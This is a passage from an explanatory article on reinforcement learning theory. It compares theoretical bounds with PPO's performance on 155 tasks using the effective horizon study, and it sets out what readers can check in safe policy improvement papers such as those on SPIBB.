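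These grades describe the type of promise, so they can overrate a particular experiment. SPIBB belongs in the middle grade when its threshold is two million visits. With a threshold of seven, the theorem no longer gives a useful probability bound, and the method only encourages safety.

### Comparing bounds with results

Researchers can test whether a theoretical bound is relevant to practice by computing it for the tasks on which deep algorithms are run. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan did this for 155 tasks in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023): 67 based on Atari games, 55 on Procgen games and 33 on small grid mazes. They shortened some of the tasks and listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions per task. All the tasks are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.

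The bounds concern how many steps an algorithm needs to find the best policy, not whether it is safe. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 95 tasks. The table compares five bounds with the number of steps PPO needed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the bound puts the tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty.

| Bound | Rank correlation | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|
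| Worst case over all tasks of the same length | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Planning a limited number of steps ahead | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Systematic exploration | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound for systematic exploration is closest in size but hardly predicts which tasks are difficult. It also applies to algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states, which PPO does not do. For 63% of the tasks, the worst-case bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, while predicting success every time would have been right for 61%.

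The effective horizon comes from a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random actions, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A possible actions and T steps in the task, this takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. The effective horizon H is defined by A^H = A^k × m, using the values of k and m that make H smallest. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

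Laidlaw and colleagues found the idea for this bound by studying the same 155 tasks on which they then tested it. When they used it to predict how much adding intermediate rewards would speed up learning, the typical prediction for DQN was off by a factor of 12, whereas assuming no effect would have been off by a factor of 1.9. The theorem covers the simple algorithm but does not cover PPO.

Researchers could test safety theorems the same way. With a complete table of a task, a program can compute the largest advantage in any state or the exact change in occupancy after an update, which samples alone cannot establish. It could then compare TRPO's or CPO's bound with the actual loss for each update.

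### What a theorem can still contribute

A theorem that guarantees nothing at the settings used may still have led to a better algorithm. SPIBB's proof identifies poorly sampled actions as the source of danger, and copying the baseline for those actions helps even when an assumption fails. The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from random actions instead, SPIBB still clearly outperformed its rivals in the worst 1% of runs, although it was not completely safe with low thresholds and 20 or fewer trajectories.

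Scholl and colleagues found that methods that restrict changes to the policy, as the SPIBB proofs require, did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. Methods that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions did better on average. This is a good reason to prefer restrictions where a bad policy would do serious harm, but the evidence comes from only two benchmarks.

Laroche's and Scholl's groups both disclosed how far their experiments departed from the theory. Readers can therefore work out what a theorem implies about an experiment, but they often have to do the calculation themselves.

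### What to look for in a claim of safety

A reader should be able to find four things in a paper that claims a guarantee:

- **The theorem's quantities.** For SPIBB, these are the visit threshold, δ, the discount factor, the largest return, and the numbers of states and actions. If the theorem contains a maximum over all states, an average over samples is a different quantity.
- **Their values in the experiment.** These should be the settings behind the reported scores, with an account of how the researchers chose them and whether a user could choose them the same way.
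- **The resulting bound.** It should be in the same units as the scores, next to the baseline's performance and the range of possible returns. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, "at most 8 below a baseline of 29.5, with 99% probability" is a weak but meaningful guarantee.
- **Who checked the conditions, and how.** The code may enforce a condition exactly, as SPIBB does when it copies the baseline's probabilities. Researchers may have measured it on samples, which can miss rare states. Or they may only have assumed it, as they usually do when a theorem requires a neural network to represent the true values.
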